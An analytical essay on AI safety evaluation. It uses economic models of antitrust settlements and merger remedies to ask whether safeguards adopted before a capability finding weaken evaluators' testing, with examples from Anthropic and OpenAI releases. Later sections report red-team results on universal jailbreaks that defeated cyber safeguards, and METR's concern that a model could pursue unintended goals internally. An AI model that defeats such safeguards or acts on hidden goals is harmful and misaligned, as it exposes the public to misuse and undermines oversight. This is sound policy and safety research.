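Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful practice costs society 1 and a harmless one benefits it by 0.5. An investigation costs 0.2, half of which falls on the firm, and proves harm half the time. The firm earns 1 from the practice, pays a fine of 0.4 if the authority proves harm, and has a start-up cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The authority then investigates only if it puts the chance of harm above 40%.

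| Chance that an available practice is harmful | Share of adopted practices investigated, without commitments | What happens with commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | None | No investigations |
| 40% to 43% | Up to 16% | Either no change, or every firm offers a small commitment and nobody investigates |
| 43% to 48% | 16% to 37.5% | No change |
| 48% to 75% | 37.5% to 100% | Some harmful firms offer a commitment, and the authority investigates 37.5% of the firms that offer nothing |
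| Above 75% | 100% | As in the row above |

If the chance of harm is 80% and there are no commitments, the authority investigates every practice it sees. This deters firms from 80% of the harmful practices open to them and from only 10% of the harmless ones.

With commitments, a firm that admits its practice is harmful has to offer to give up only 30% of it, because the authority saves the cost of an investigation that might have failed. The firm would lose 0.8 on average if the authority investigated, and 0.3 × 1 by making the offer. It is indifferent if the authority investigates 37.5% of the firms that make no offer. So about 77% of firms with harmful practices make the offer, and the rest stay silent so that the authority can't tell them from harmless firms. A harmless firm has no reason to make an offer, since it would lose only 0.1 from an investigation.

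Firms now adopt 70% of the harmful practices open to them, up from 20%, and expected welfare per opportunity falls from about −0.06 to −0.33. Polo and Rey prove that commitments always reduce welfare when they lead to this partial separation of harmful from harmless firms, which happens when practices are likely to be harmful.

The results are less clear-cut when harm is less likely. Even a harmless firm may then find the smallest acceptable commitment cheaper than an investigation. Every firm can offer it, and the authority accepts without learning which practices were harmful. This cannot improve welfare if the authority would otherwise have investigated every time, but it might in some cases where investigations would have been rare anyway. In the example, with a 42% chance of harm, welfare is slightly lower with the commitments (−0.11) than without them (−0.10).

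Much of the damage arises because the firm makes the offer and so keeps all the benefit of avoiding an investigation. Polo and Rey suggest that authorities might ignore their own cost savings when deciding whether a commitment is large enough. In the example with an 80% chance of harm, this would raise the smallest acceptable commitment from 30% to 50% of the practice, and the rate of investigation among silent firms from 37.5% to 62.5%. An evaluator could apply the same rule by considering only whether a safeguard deals with the harm, and ignoring the days of testing it would save.

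### Announcing a policy and keeping to it

If settlements weaken enforcement, an authority might try to limit them. In *Commitments in Antitrust*, Choné, Souam and Vialfont (2012) model an authority that announces how often it will invite commitments. A commitment in their model ends the practice completely but spares the firm a fine. The chances of detection and conviction are fixed, so the model isolates the effect on deterrence but does not address how hard the authority searches.

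Suppose the authority detects half of all harmful practices, wins half of its trials and imposes a fine of 100. Suppose also that the periods before detection, during the investigation and after trial are equally long. If the authority takes every case it detects to trial, it deters any firm that would gain less than about 9 per period from the practice. If it invites commitments in half of its cases, it deters only firms that would gain less than about 5. If it always invites them, it deters nobody, because a firm can adopt the practice and give it up without a fine if the authority notices.

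That loss of deterrence may still be acceptable, because commitments stop harmful conduct sooner and also stop it in cases the authority would have lost at trial. Choné and colleagues find that the authority should always invite commitments if the practices most profitable to firms are also the most harmful to consumers, since the firms it fails to deter then do the least damage. It should never invite them if the most profitable practices are the least harmful.

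Rationing has the same weakness as the promise to investigate. Once a case is open, the authority always prefers a commitment, which ends the harm immediately, to a trial, which takes time and may fail. Firms expect this and ignore the announcement unless published guidelines or the law bind the authority to it. According to Polo and Rey, a 2014 article by the same three economists, *On the Optimal Use of Commitment Decisions under European Competition Law*, also concluded that the best policy may not be credible. An evaluator that promised to finish its search before discussing any safeguard would be similarly tempted to break its promise if a developer offered a good one early in the search.

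Gautier and Petit (2018), in *Optimal Enforcement of Competition Policy*, take a more favourable view of commitments. As Polo and Rey describe the model, the authority chooses between a full investigation and commitments of any size, and can use commitments to treat firms differently according to the harm their practices do. Gautier and Petit focus on what happens after a firm has adopted a practice, but they too acknowledge that commitments can weaken deterrence.

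### What the developer knows

Franzoni's result and Polo and Rey's both depend on the accused party knowing the truth. A developer often does not know what its model can do, which is one reason it invites evaluators. If the developer knows no more than the evaluator, its refusal to add a safeguard tells the evaluator nothing new about the model and gives the evaluator no reason to search less.

However, the developer does not need to know much for the effect to return. In Franzoni's example, 27% of the guilty accept the offer. Suppose that only some of the developers whose models have the capability know about it, and that the rest refuse the offer because they think their models probably lack it. Franzoni did not study this case, but his formulas imply that thoroughness after a refusal is still 0.211 as long as at least 27% of the developers whose models have the capability know about it.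 If only 10% know, thoroughness is about 0.237, and if none do, it stays at 0.25. Developers run their own tests before evaluators arrive and keep much of the detail to themselves, so some version of his effect probably applies to them.

Franzoni's enforcer knows that the accused is informed, so it is right to be reassured by a refusal to settle. An evaluator could be wrongly reassured by a developer's silence if the developer hasn't looked for problems. The evaluator would then cut back its search without good reason, and the public would be left with an AI model that neither side had tested properly.

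Developers may even prefer not to check whether they are at fault. In Franzoni's equilibrium, a guilty party expects to pay 21.1 whether it accepts or refuses a settlement, so an offender who did not know he was guilty would gain nothing by finding out. He would not pay for a test if fear of the enforcer were his only reason to run it. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) examines the related problem of firms that avoid checking their own compliance with environmental rules because regulators could use the results against them.

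Frontier developers have other reasons to test, including their own safety frameworks and wanting to sell a reliable product. But a safeguard offered before the finding does little to encourage internal testing unless it is clearly less burdensome for the developer than being caught. A developer that discloses its own bad results also makes silent developers look better, so evaluators have less reason to search their models. Inferring that the silent developers are better is sound only if they have tested as carefully.

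### A safeguard is not a fine

A fine of 20 costs the offender 20 and brings the enforcer 20. The harm a safeguard prevents may be much larger or much smaller than its cost to the developer, so the trade-off in Franzoni's argument is different for safeguards.

Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability with probability 0.5 and would do harm of 100 if released without a safeguard. A finding stops the release, which averts the harm and costs the developer 100. The cost parameter for searching is again 200. With no safeguard on offer, thoroughness is 0.25 and expected harm is 0.5 × 0.75 × 100 = 37.5. Now add a filter that costs the developer 10 and removes 80% of the harm, and assume that developers know what their models can do. A developer with the capability is indifferent about the filter when thoroughness after a refusal is 0.1. This happens when three-quarters of these developers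 accept it. Expected harm is

0.5 × (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 100) = 18.75

The evaluator searches much less thoroughly, yet expected harm halves. But if developers knew nothing and refused the filter, and the evaluator still took refusal as a good sign and searched at 0.1, expected harm would rise to 45. So the benefit depends on what developers know as well as on how good the filter is.

The developer also needs a reason to accept. Evaluators cannot impose fines, and most of them cannot block a release, so a finding may cause a developer only some embarrassment and a few weeks' delay. If that loss is worth 30 instead of 100, the developer expects to lose at most 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 by refusing, and it will not pay 10 for a filter. The evaluator then learns nothing from the refusal and keeps searching at 0.25. This makes Franzoni's effect least likely where evaluators are weakest. Developers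 facing weak evaluators may still add filters because of liability, customers or their own policies, but those filters do not show that they fear the evaluator.

Polo and Rey's result on deterrence applies less easily to AI developers than their result on search. Their firms choose whether to adopt a harmful practice, and commitments make adopting one more attractive, but a developer may not have chosen its model's capabilities. If the firms adopted every practice whatever the authority did, commitments would still reduce the rate of investigation, but the formulas imply that expected welfare would not change. The firm always offers just enough to match what the authority would expect from an investigation, so the only loss is what the investigation would have revealed.

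But developers do choose how carefully to test and whether to train a model further in a risky area. A developer that expects to settle any concern with a modest filter would have less reason to make these decisions carefully, under Polo and Rey's argument. Franzoni's condition on harm and private gain is harder to apply. It treats money recovered from offenders as an offset to the harm, and no payment could offset a successful biological attack. It also doesn't allow for a remedy that prevents the harm.

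### When every developer offers a safeguard

In the Polo and Rey model, harmless firms also make commitments when a small one would cost them less than an investigation. Developers of harmless models can face a similar choice. An evaluation takes up their engineers' time and may delay a launch, while a filter on biological questions affects few customers. A precautionary classification can likewise be less of a burden than an evaluation. If developers adopt it for harmless and dangerous models alike, evaluators can't infer from it whether a model has the capability.

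In Polo and Rey's model, the authority has to close the case when it accepts a commitment. No general rule requires an evaluator to stop testing because the developer has added a filter. An evaluator that continues is in case B from the previous section, with less reason to search but still some. Whether a safeguard ends the search or only weakens it therefore depends on the contract. If the two sides agree to drop capability testing in return for strict safeguards, their agreement ends the search, as closing the case does in the model.

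In these economists' models, the parties cannot bargain again after a conviction. Franzoni fixes the penalty in advance. If offenders could expect to negotiate it down from 100 to 50 once convicted, the enforcer would investigate half as thoroughly after a refusal (0.106 instead of 0.211), and the best settlement it could obtain beforehand would fall by three-quarters, from 21.1 to 5.3. By the same logic, a developer that expects lenient terms after a finding has less reason to offer a strong safeguard before it. The effect reverses if developers would otherwise ignore most findings, as in case D1 of the previous section, because a fix that reliably follows a finding then gives the developer more reason to settle early.

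## What does merger control show about negotiated remedies?

Merger control is the closest institutional parallel to AI evaluation. A competition authority has to judge a merger before the firms combine, so it must predict whether the merger will cause harm. The firms know their businesses far better than the authority does. If the authority has concerns, the firms can offer to change the deal, most often by selling part of the combined business to another company. Authorities have reviewed thousands of mergers, and some have checked years later whether the changes worked. None of this evidence concerns AI, but it comes from real negotiations, whereas the previous section relied mostly on models.

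### A short inquiry and a long one

The European Commission reviews mergers in two phases. *How Effective is European Merger Control?* (Duso, Gugler and Yurtoglu, 2006) describes a first phase of 25 working days, after which the Commission can approve the merger, with or without a remedy, but cannot block it. If it still has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, after which it can also block the merger.

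A first-phase remedy resembles a remedy before the finding, because the authority has a suspicion and little time to test it. A second-phase remedy is closer to one after the finding, although the firms still make their offer before the authority's final decision.

Lyons and Medvedev (2007), in *Bargaining over Remedies in Merger Regulation*, count 3,098 European Commission merger decisions between September 1990 and the end of 2006. The Commission accepted remedies in 140 cases in the first phase and 79 in the second, and blocked 19 mergers. Nearly two-thirds of the remedy cases were therefore settled in the first phase, which by rule ended them without the long second-phase inquiry. In AI evaluation, whether an early agreement on safeguards cuts the evaluation short depends on the contract.

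### What each side can fall back on

The terms of a remedy depend on what each side would get without an agreement. Farrell (2003), in *Negotiation and Merger Remedies*, explores this with a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution. It predicts that the two sides will choose the agreement that maximises

(V − V₀) × (P − P₀)^b

where V is the value of the agreement to the authority, P is the firms' profit, V₀ and P₀ are what each side gets if talks fail, and b is the firms' bargaining power.

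Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authority and the firms have equal bargaining power (b = 1) and are dividing 100 units between consumers and the firms. If talks fail, they go to court, where the authority expects to win 60 for consumers, the firms expect to keep 20, and the other 20 is lost to costs and delay. The formula gives consumers 70. If the authority has a weaker case and expects to win 30, while the firms expect to keep 50, consumers get 40. If the authority cannot stop the merger at all, the firms can keep all 100 by walking away, and consumers get nothing. Most AI evaluators are close to this last position, unless outside pressure would leave the developer worse off for refusing a safeguard.

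An authority's power to block a merger matters even when it isn't used. Duso and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged 63 mergers in its 1998 and 1999 fiscal years. The firms restructured 41 of the deals by agreement and abandoned 18, leaving four for the courts. In Europe, judges overturned three of the European Commission's prohibitions in the early 2000s. The Commission then blocked only one merger from 2002 to 2005, and Duso and colleagues thought further prohibitions had become politically almost impossible. Firms have less reason to offer a strong remedy when the authority is unwilling to block their merger.

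A late offer can also weaken the authority's position. Firms in the United States sometimes propose a remedy near the end of an investigation, or after the agency has sued, so that a judge has to decide whether the remedy is enough. Ferguson (2026), in *Eleventh-Hour Antitrust Remedy Proposals and Litigating the Fix*, complains that the agency has by then spent its resources preparing a case against a merger that no longer exists. The agency may have only days to assess the new proposal, and even a poor remedy makes the case harder to win. An evaluator would face a similar problem if a developer announced a new safeguard just before launch and argued that it made the earlier findings irrelevant.

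Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, believes that refusing to settle makes this worse, because firms then save their offers for the judge. He is defending his own policy against his predecessors', and he does not test the claim in his speech. The economist John Kwoka and the law professor Spencer Weber Waller want less negotiation. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Merger Remedies Conference Call* (2021), they propose that firms make their best offer at the start and that agencies simply accept or reject it.

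Farrell also warns against counting the firms' interests twice. Suppose a remedy would benefit consumers by 40 and cost the firms 30, for a net gain to society of 10. The firms will oppose it because of the 30. If the authority's staff also subtract 30 from the benefit, because they care about society as a whole, the two sides together value the remedy at (40 − 30) − 30 = −20 and drop it. If the staff argue only for consumers, the total is 40 − 30 = 10, and the remedy survives. This calculation uses a cruder model, which adds the two sides' interests together, and Farrell calls the whole analysis exploratory. But it gives an evaluator a reason to let the developer argue about its own launch costs, which it will certainly do.

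### How the threat of a long inquiry shapes the first offer

Lyons and Medvedev ask what firms will offer in the first phase if a rejected offer leads to a second. In their model, the firms know how much of the acquired business they could keep without harming competition. The authority can only estimate this amount, and its estimate may be too high or too low. It accepts the offer only if the firms ask to keep less than the estimate. Otherwise it opens a second phase, which costs the firms money and reveals the correct remedy.

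Let t be the share the firms could safely keep, s the largest possible error in the authority's first estimate, K the cost of a second phase to the firms, and π their profit from keeping everything. All errors up to s in either direction are equally likely. The firms do best by asking to keep

t + ½ × (s − K/π)

as long as K/π is below 3s. If a second phase would cost more than that, they ask for t − s, which the authority is certain to accept. The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which the firms could safely keep 70% of the business and the first estimate can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points.

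| Cost of a second phase, as a share of full merger profit | Share the firms ask to keep | First-phase offer | Chance of a second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 78% | Too weak | 70% |
| 20% | 70% | Correct | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | Stronger than necessary | 25% |
| 60% | 50% | Stronger than necessary | 0% |

Firms that don't much mind a long inquiry make a weak offer, because if it is rejected they still get the correct remedy later. Firms that would find the inquiry expensive give up assets they could safely have kept. In the model, firms would never offer too little if there were no second phase and a rejected offer meant the merger was prohibited.

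A more accurate first estimate can turn a weak offer into one that is stronger than necessary. With the cost of a second phase fixed at 20% and the correct share at 70%, firms ask to keep 72.5% when the estimate can be wrong by 25 points, and 65% when it can be wrong by 10. As the possible error shrinks further towards zero, the offer moves back to 70%. The firms usually profit from better accuracy too, since they face less risk of a second phase. They don't when a second phase costs them little, because better accuracy then reduces their chance of getting a weak offer accepted.

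For AI evaluators, this suggests that thorough testing can improve the safeguard a developer offers, provided rejecting a poor one has consequences. An evaluator with a fixed five-day slot and no right to extend it cannot threaten a second phase of testing.

Lyons and Medvedev hold the authority's effort fixed, so their model does not show how an offer affects it, a question they leave to future work. They also assume that the authority infers nothing from the size of the offer, partly because judges would probably reject a remedy that the authority's own evidence did not support. This assumption removes the mechanism behind Franzoni's result, in which an enforcer searches less because a refusal to settle looks like a sign of innocence.

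### Remedies that reveal what the firms know

A merger can cut the firms' costs, and some of the savings may reach consumers through lower prices. The firms know how large the savings will be, but the competition authority does not. In *Settlement in Merger Cases*, Chopard, Cortade and Cosnita (2008) show that how firms respond when the authority demands a remedy can reveal some of this information. In their basic model, the authority asks two equal partners to sell a share, d, of one partner's assets, and blocks the merger if they refuse. The firms accept only if the merger, before any sale, would multiply their joint profit by more than 2 / (2 − d). If the authority asks for half of one partner's assets, they accept only if the merger would raise joint profit by more than a third.

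Accepting a remedy therefore suggests that a merger has large savings, and refusing suggests that the savings are small. In Franzoni's model, refusing a settlement is instead a good sign, because the suspect only faces an investigation, while merging firms that refuse lose the whole deal. An evaluator cannot tell what a developer's refusal means without knowing what the developer loses by refusing.

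When a competition authority makes a single demand, the merging firms can only accept or refuse. Andreea Cosnita and Jean-Philippe Tropeano, in work circulated in 2005 and published in 2009, designed a menu that combines remedies with a further instrument, so that the firms' choice reveals how much the merger would save them. The following example illustrates the principle with a fee, using Chopard and colleagues' profit formula and invented numbers. Each partner earned 1 before the merger, and the authority lets them either sell 30% of one partner's assets or keep all the assets and pay 0.5.

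If the merger would raise the firms' joint profit from 2 to 2.4, selling assets would leave them with 2.04 and paying would leave them with 1.9, so they sell. If it would raise their profit to 4, selling would leave them with 3.4 and paying with 3.5, so they pay. The firms in the more efficient merger therefore keep their assets, and the authority learns from the firms' choice which kind of merger it is facing, without a longer inquiry.

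An AI developer could similarly choose between lasting restrictions on its model and a longer evaluation that might show the restrictions are unnecessary. Developers confident that their models were harmless would tend to choose the evaluation. But the choice would reveal little if developers did not know what their models could do. Someone would also need the power to enforce both options.

### Selling assets and making promises

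Merger authorities distinguish structural remedies, which change who owns what (such as selling a factory), from behavioural remedies, which are promises about future conduct (such as supplying rivals on fair terms). Balto and Parker, two former FTC officials, explain that US courts and agencies have generally preferred asset sales because a clean sale can restore a competitor without continuing supervision, while a promise requires someone to watch for every way the firm might evade it. Ferguson notes that when the publisher Penguin Random House proposed to keep parts of a merged company bidding against each other for books, the judge called this an "unenforceable promise".

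Most AI safeguards are behavioural in this sense. Refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access protect the public only while the developer maintains them, and a software update can weaken any of them. Removing dangerous material from the training data is closer to a structural remedy, because the developer cannot restore the missing knowledge by changing a setting, though further training might.

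Structural remedies can fail too. Balto and Parker describe the case of Schnucks, a supermarket chain that bought its main competitor in St. Louis and had twelve months to sell 24 stores. It let the stores run down before the sale. The FTC obtained a $3 million penalty and the sale of two more stores, but competition had already suffered. By analogy, a developer could weaken a safeguard after agreeing to it, so an evaluator would need to check the version that customers get.

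Farrell points out that the authority may not be able to rely even on the buyer of the assets. The buyer and the merging firms can all earn more if the buyer competes weakly, so they may agree on a package that only looks adequate and share the gain through a lower price for the assets. The buyer then has little reason to warn the authority. If the price is already fixed, though, the buyer wants the strongest package it can get. An evaluator should likewise be cautious about assurances from a contractor or business partner whose income depends on the developer's release going ahead.

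### How often the remedies worked

The FTC's first large review, published in 1999, covered 35 orders from 1990 to 1994. According to Duso and colleagues, FTC staff judged from interviews that the buyer had become a viable competitor in 28 of 37 asset sales. The count was 19 of 22 for sales of an entire business and 9 of 15 for sales of selected assets. Balto and Parker report that the seller and buyer had continuing ties in nineteen sales. In six of these, the relationship was so damaging that the buyer could not operate effectively, and in seven it harmed competition.

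The European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* (2005) reviewed 40 cases containing 96 remedies. Duso and colleagues report ratings for 85 of them, based on interviews. Commission staff judged 57% of these effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective, and could not classify the rest. A remedy counted as effective if it had clearly achieved its aim for competition. Remedies may succeed less often outside mergers. A study of European antitrust remedies found fewer than half fully effective, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025).

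In a second American review, the FTC (2017) examined 89 orders from 2006 to 2012. It studied 50 in depth, interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data from almost as many. Kwoka told The Capitol Forum that the FTC's favourable account rested on a loose definition of success and that many remedies had still failed. He cited 44% for cases in which the FTC had not required the sale of a whole business unit. He described this as a share of all failures, but it is probably the failure rate for partial sales, because he compared it with that rate in the 1999 review, which was 40% on the figures above. In October 2021 Chopra, an outgoing FTC commissioner, called the 2017 study "neither rigorous nor reliable" and suggested that the agency consider withdrawing it.

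Kwoka's evidence is also disputed. In *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, he combined earlier studies of completed mergers and concluded that US agencies accepted too many remedies that failed. FTC economists Michael Vita and David Osinski replied that his sample was too small and badly chosen. Vita objected that it included cases from the 1970s and airline and rail mergers handled by other agencies. They also wrote, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *FTC Economists’ Paper Discredits Claims of Inappropriately “Weak” Merger Enforcement*, that several of the studies he used did not assess whether the remedy had worked. These objections weaken Kwoka's general conclusion about remedies, but they do not show that the remedies succeeded.

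Duso and colleagues used share prices, rather than the authorities' own judgement, to assess decisions on 167 large mergers that the Commission reviewed between 1990 and 2002. If the announcement of a merger pushes up rivals' share prices, investors may expect weaker competition and higher prices across the industry. A decision that fully restores competition should then reverse that gain. Prohibitions roughly did so. Remedies also helped when the Commission applied them to harmful mergers in the first phase, but second-phase remedies were on the whole ineffective or even made things worse.

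This finding does not fit neatly with Lyons and Medvedev's model, in which the second phase always reveals the correct remedy. It also does not prove that remedies work because they come early, since the Commission settles many straightforward cases in the first phase, leaving harder ones for the second, and a good remedy may not exist for those. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can depend on leaks and on how predictable the decision was. Duso and colleagues adjusted for expected decisions and found similar results using company accounts, but they could not assign mergers to a phase at random.

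These studies assess the remedies but don't measure how hard the authority searched. They do show that agreeing to a remedy is weak evidence that it will work, so evaluators have reason to test a promised safeguard before relying on it.

### Powers that AI evaluators lack

The Commission can block a merger, and the FTC can ask a court to do so, but most AI evaluators can neither block a model's release nor ask a court to block it. The law sets the Commission's deadlines, while AI evaluators have to negotiate theirs with the developer. Merger authorities also publish their decisions, which allowed Duso and colleagues to identify the merging firms' rivals and test the results independently. An AI evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish details of its findings.

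Balto and Parker recall that before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the US government usually tried to undo mergers years after the firms had combined. By then the firms had mixed their assets, and there was often little left to separate. The Act required firms to wait before completing a merger, which gave the agencies time to seek an injunction. AI evaluators have no such waiting period. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies.

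## Do safeguards adopted before a finding weaken the search for the capability?

When an AI developer adopts a precautionary classification, it applies the safeguards for a capability threshold that tests cannot rule out the model has reached, and it can release the model before that is settled. No rule stops the testing at that point, whereas a first-phase merger remedy ends the review. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about several of these decisions to show what testing had found beforehand and, less clearly, what happened to the testing afterwards.

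### Four precautionary decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires them when Anthropic has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below that threshold.

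Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to put these protections on its next leading model, Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025), before it knew whether they would be necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice running them.

The test results were mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 between the two scores was acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The actual ratio, about 2.5, was acceptable but too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out ASL-3. Opus 4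 also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 pointed to ASL-3 and one below 0.50 pointed away from it. Biosecurity staff from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days and saw substantially more risk in some steps towards a weapon, but also errors that would have defeated many attackers.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that block content related to biological weapons, rewards for people who report ways around them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. It promised to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove the protections if the model was below the threshold. In August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic still called the safeguards precautionary.

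OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High without definitive evidence that it met that threshold (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, July 2025). Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

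Outside testers had found reasons for both concern and reassurance. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven invited experts spent three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Signature Science, a national-security contractor, found no significant help with designing new biological threats.

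The safeguards included refusals and systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 in August.

The first precautionary classification in cybersecurity came in February 2026, for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for High capability but not sufficient, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones.

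The security company Irregular got a more reassuring result from its own CyScenarioBench, which its *Model Evaluation* describes as a set of multi-stage attack tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them. OpenAI still treated the model as High in cyber capability. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts, and required identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions. A month later, OpenAI extended High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

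In August 2026, OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, but in September it definitively classified the model as Critical. So taking precautions before a finding does not always leave the question unresolved. But OpenAI could draw on its own tests, and the change does not show whether outside evaluators searched more or less thoroughly in the meantime.

### Why the search might weaken

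Suppose an outside evaluator had proved in June 2025 that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic's policy would have required ASL-3 safeguards, which were already in place, so the proof would have changed little about the release. This is close to the extreme version of case B in the illustration, where the evaluator has no reason to search.

Adopting safeguards as a precaution is also most attractive when the search for the capability takes the most work. Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A developer facing months of trials can instead turn on the safeguards and release the model, after which the trials have no deadline.

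The model completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks but none of Irregular's scenarios. It might lack some ability that real operations need, or Irregular might not have drawn out its full capability. The reason for the difference may go unexamined, because OpenAI did not need to know it to choose its safeguards.

The most direct evidence that a precautionary safeguard redirects testing comes from Opus 4.1. Anthropic wrote that because the model would have ASL-3 protections, it focused its tests on confirming that the model was well below ASL-4. It ran only automated tests, without human trials or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model. It still repeated several automated ASL-3 tests, and the results were close to those for Opus 4. Anthropic also justified the lighter testing by saying the upgrade was small, which might have led to the same choice without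 any safeguards.

Even after a developer adopts safeguards, officials may want to know whether models have begun to help novices build weapons, since other developers with weaker safeguards may soon reach the same level. After the Opus 4 release, Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether existing biological tests measure the real risk. A precautionary classification lets a developer act sensibly without answering these questions.

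### What an early safeguard makes easier

A developer has less reason to dispute a result that will not delay its release. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was more accurate than earlier released models at identifying how to cause the most harm with the least effort, and OpenAI published this in its system card. If the release had depended on the model being below High, OpenAI could have objected that SecureBio tested by hand on a small, selected set of questions. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised both the early classification and the openness about outside testing. The early classification may have encouraged the openness, but this is a guess, because developers also publish unwelcome results about models they have not classified this way.

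Where developers do resent findings less, the smaller risk to an evaluator's future access offsets some of the incentive it loses.

Early safeguards also give evaluators something else to test. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had red-teamers spend 3,526 hours attacking the system that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many requests. They found six that worked on every test request and 14 that worked on most. They spent the other 2,151 hours looking for individual requests and answers that the system should have blocked, and found 132. OpenAI concluded that the jailbreaks were not a reason to delay the release.

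AISI found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak used a single message and succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests when given up to 200 attempts. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups tended to succeed sooner. The number of hours spent testing safeguards is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the search was, and the same is probably true of testing for capabilities.

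Testing safeguards is valuable, and much of it would be impossible if they were adopted only after a finding, but it does not replace a capability test. A jailbreak test measures how often safeguards fail, while the harm from each failure depends on what the model can do without them. A safeguard that a determined attacker can get through in ten hours is alarming if the model gives that attacker a decisive advantage, and much less so if it offers little more than a search engine.

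Defenders of precaution can also argue that developers still test for the next threshold after adopting safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 early but still had to show that Opus 4 was below ASL-4, so experts questioned the model about designing new weapons. A later Claude system card lists a virology trial, expert red-teaming and red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), all aimed at ASL-4. OpenAI had High cyber safeguards in place in February and still considered the Critical level for Astra six months later.

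This reply is weak because the next threshold may concern a different danger. ASL-3 concerns help to novices, whereas ASL-4 concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model could go from slightly to extremely useful to novices without helping a state laboratory at all. The later Claude card no longer lists the ASL-3 acquisition trial or ASL-3 expert red-teaming that Anthropic ran for Opus 4, although it still lists automated tests from the ASL-3 group. If the danger grows within a level, safeguards that were adequate when a model entered that level may become inadequate before it reaches the next one.

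Thresholds may also matter less than they did. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. In principle, this gives evaluators a better reason to keep measuring, because a more precise estimate could change the assessment even if it crossed no threshold.

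### Harms that release safeguards do not cover

All these replies depend on the safeguard preventing the capability from causing harm. A filter on the public product can't do that when the harm doesn't come through the product. In January 2025 METR argued that a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it, because someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model itself might pursue unintended goals while working inside the company.

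METR added that training is harder to reverse than release. A developer can withdraw a model from customers or stop using it internally, but someone can steal the weights for as long as the developer keeps them. METR therefore recommended testing earlier in development, and at the latest before widespread internal use. It considered testing before release probably necessary but insufficient.

An evaluator has reason to keep searching even when the released product has a good filter, because the filter doesn't prevent harm through theft or internal use. In case B, a safeguard that removed 80% of the harm cut the best level of thoroughness to 0.1. If 30 of the 100 units of harm could come through theft or internal use, the same filter would leave 44 units instead of 20, and the best level would be 0.22, so an evaluator that considered only the released product would stop too early. This assumes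 that a finding would lead the developer to address those harms too, perhaps by tightening security or limiting internal use.

To guard against theft, Anthropic's ASL-3 package requires two people to authorise access to the weights and limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a thief would need longer to copy a large model. But the package is aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without state backing. A week after ChatGPT agent was released, the review *ChatGPT Agent* criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls required for a High model. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

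OpenAI's safeguards for internal use were less developed than those for customers. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this could not prevent harm. It also said that its framework was ambiguously worded and was meant to require internal safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Here, a finding of long-range autonomy could have changed which safeguards the framework required, but OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

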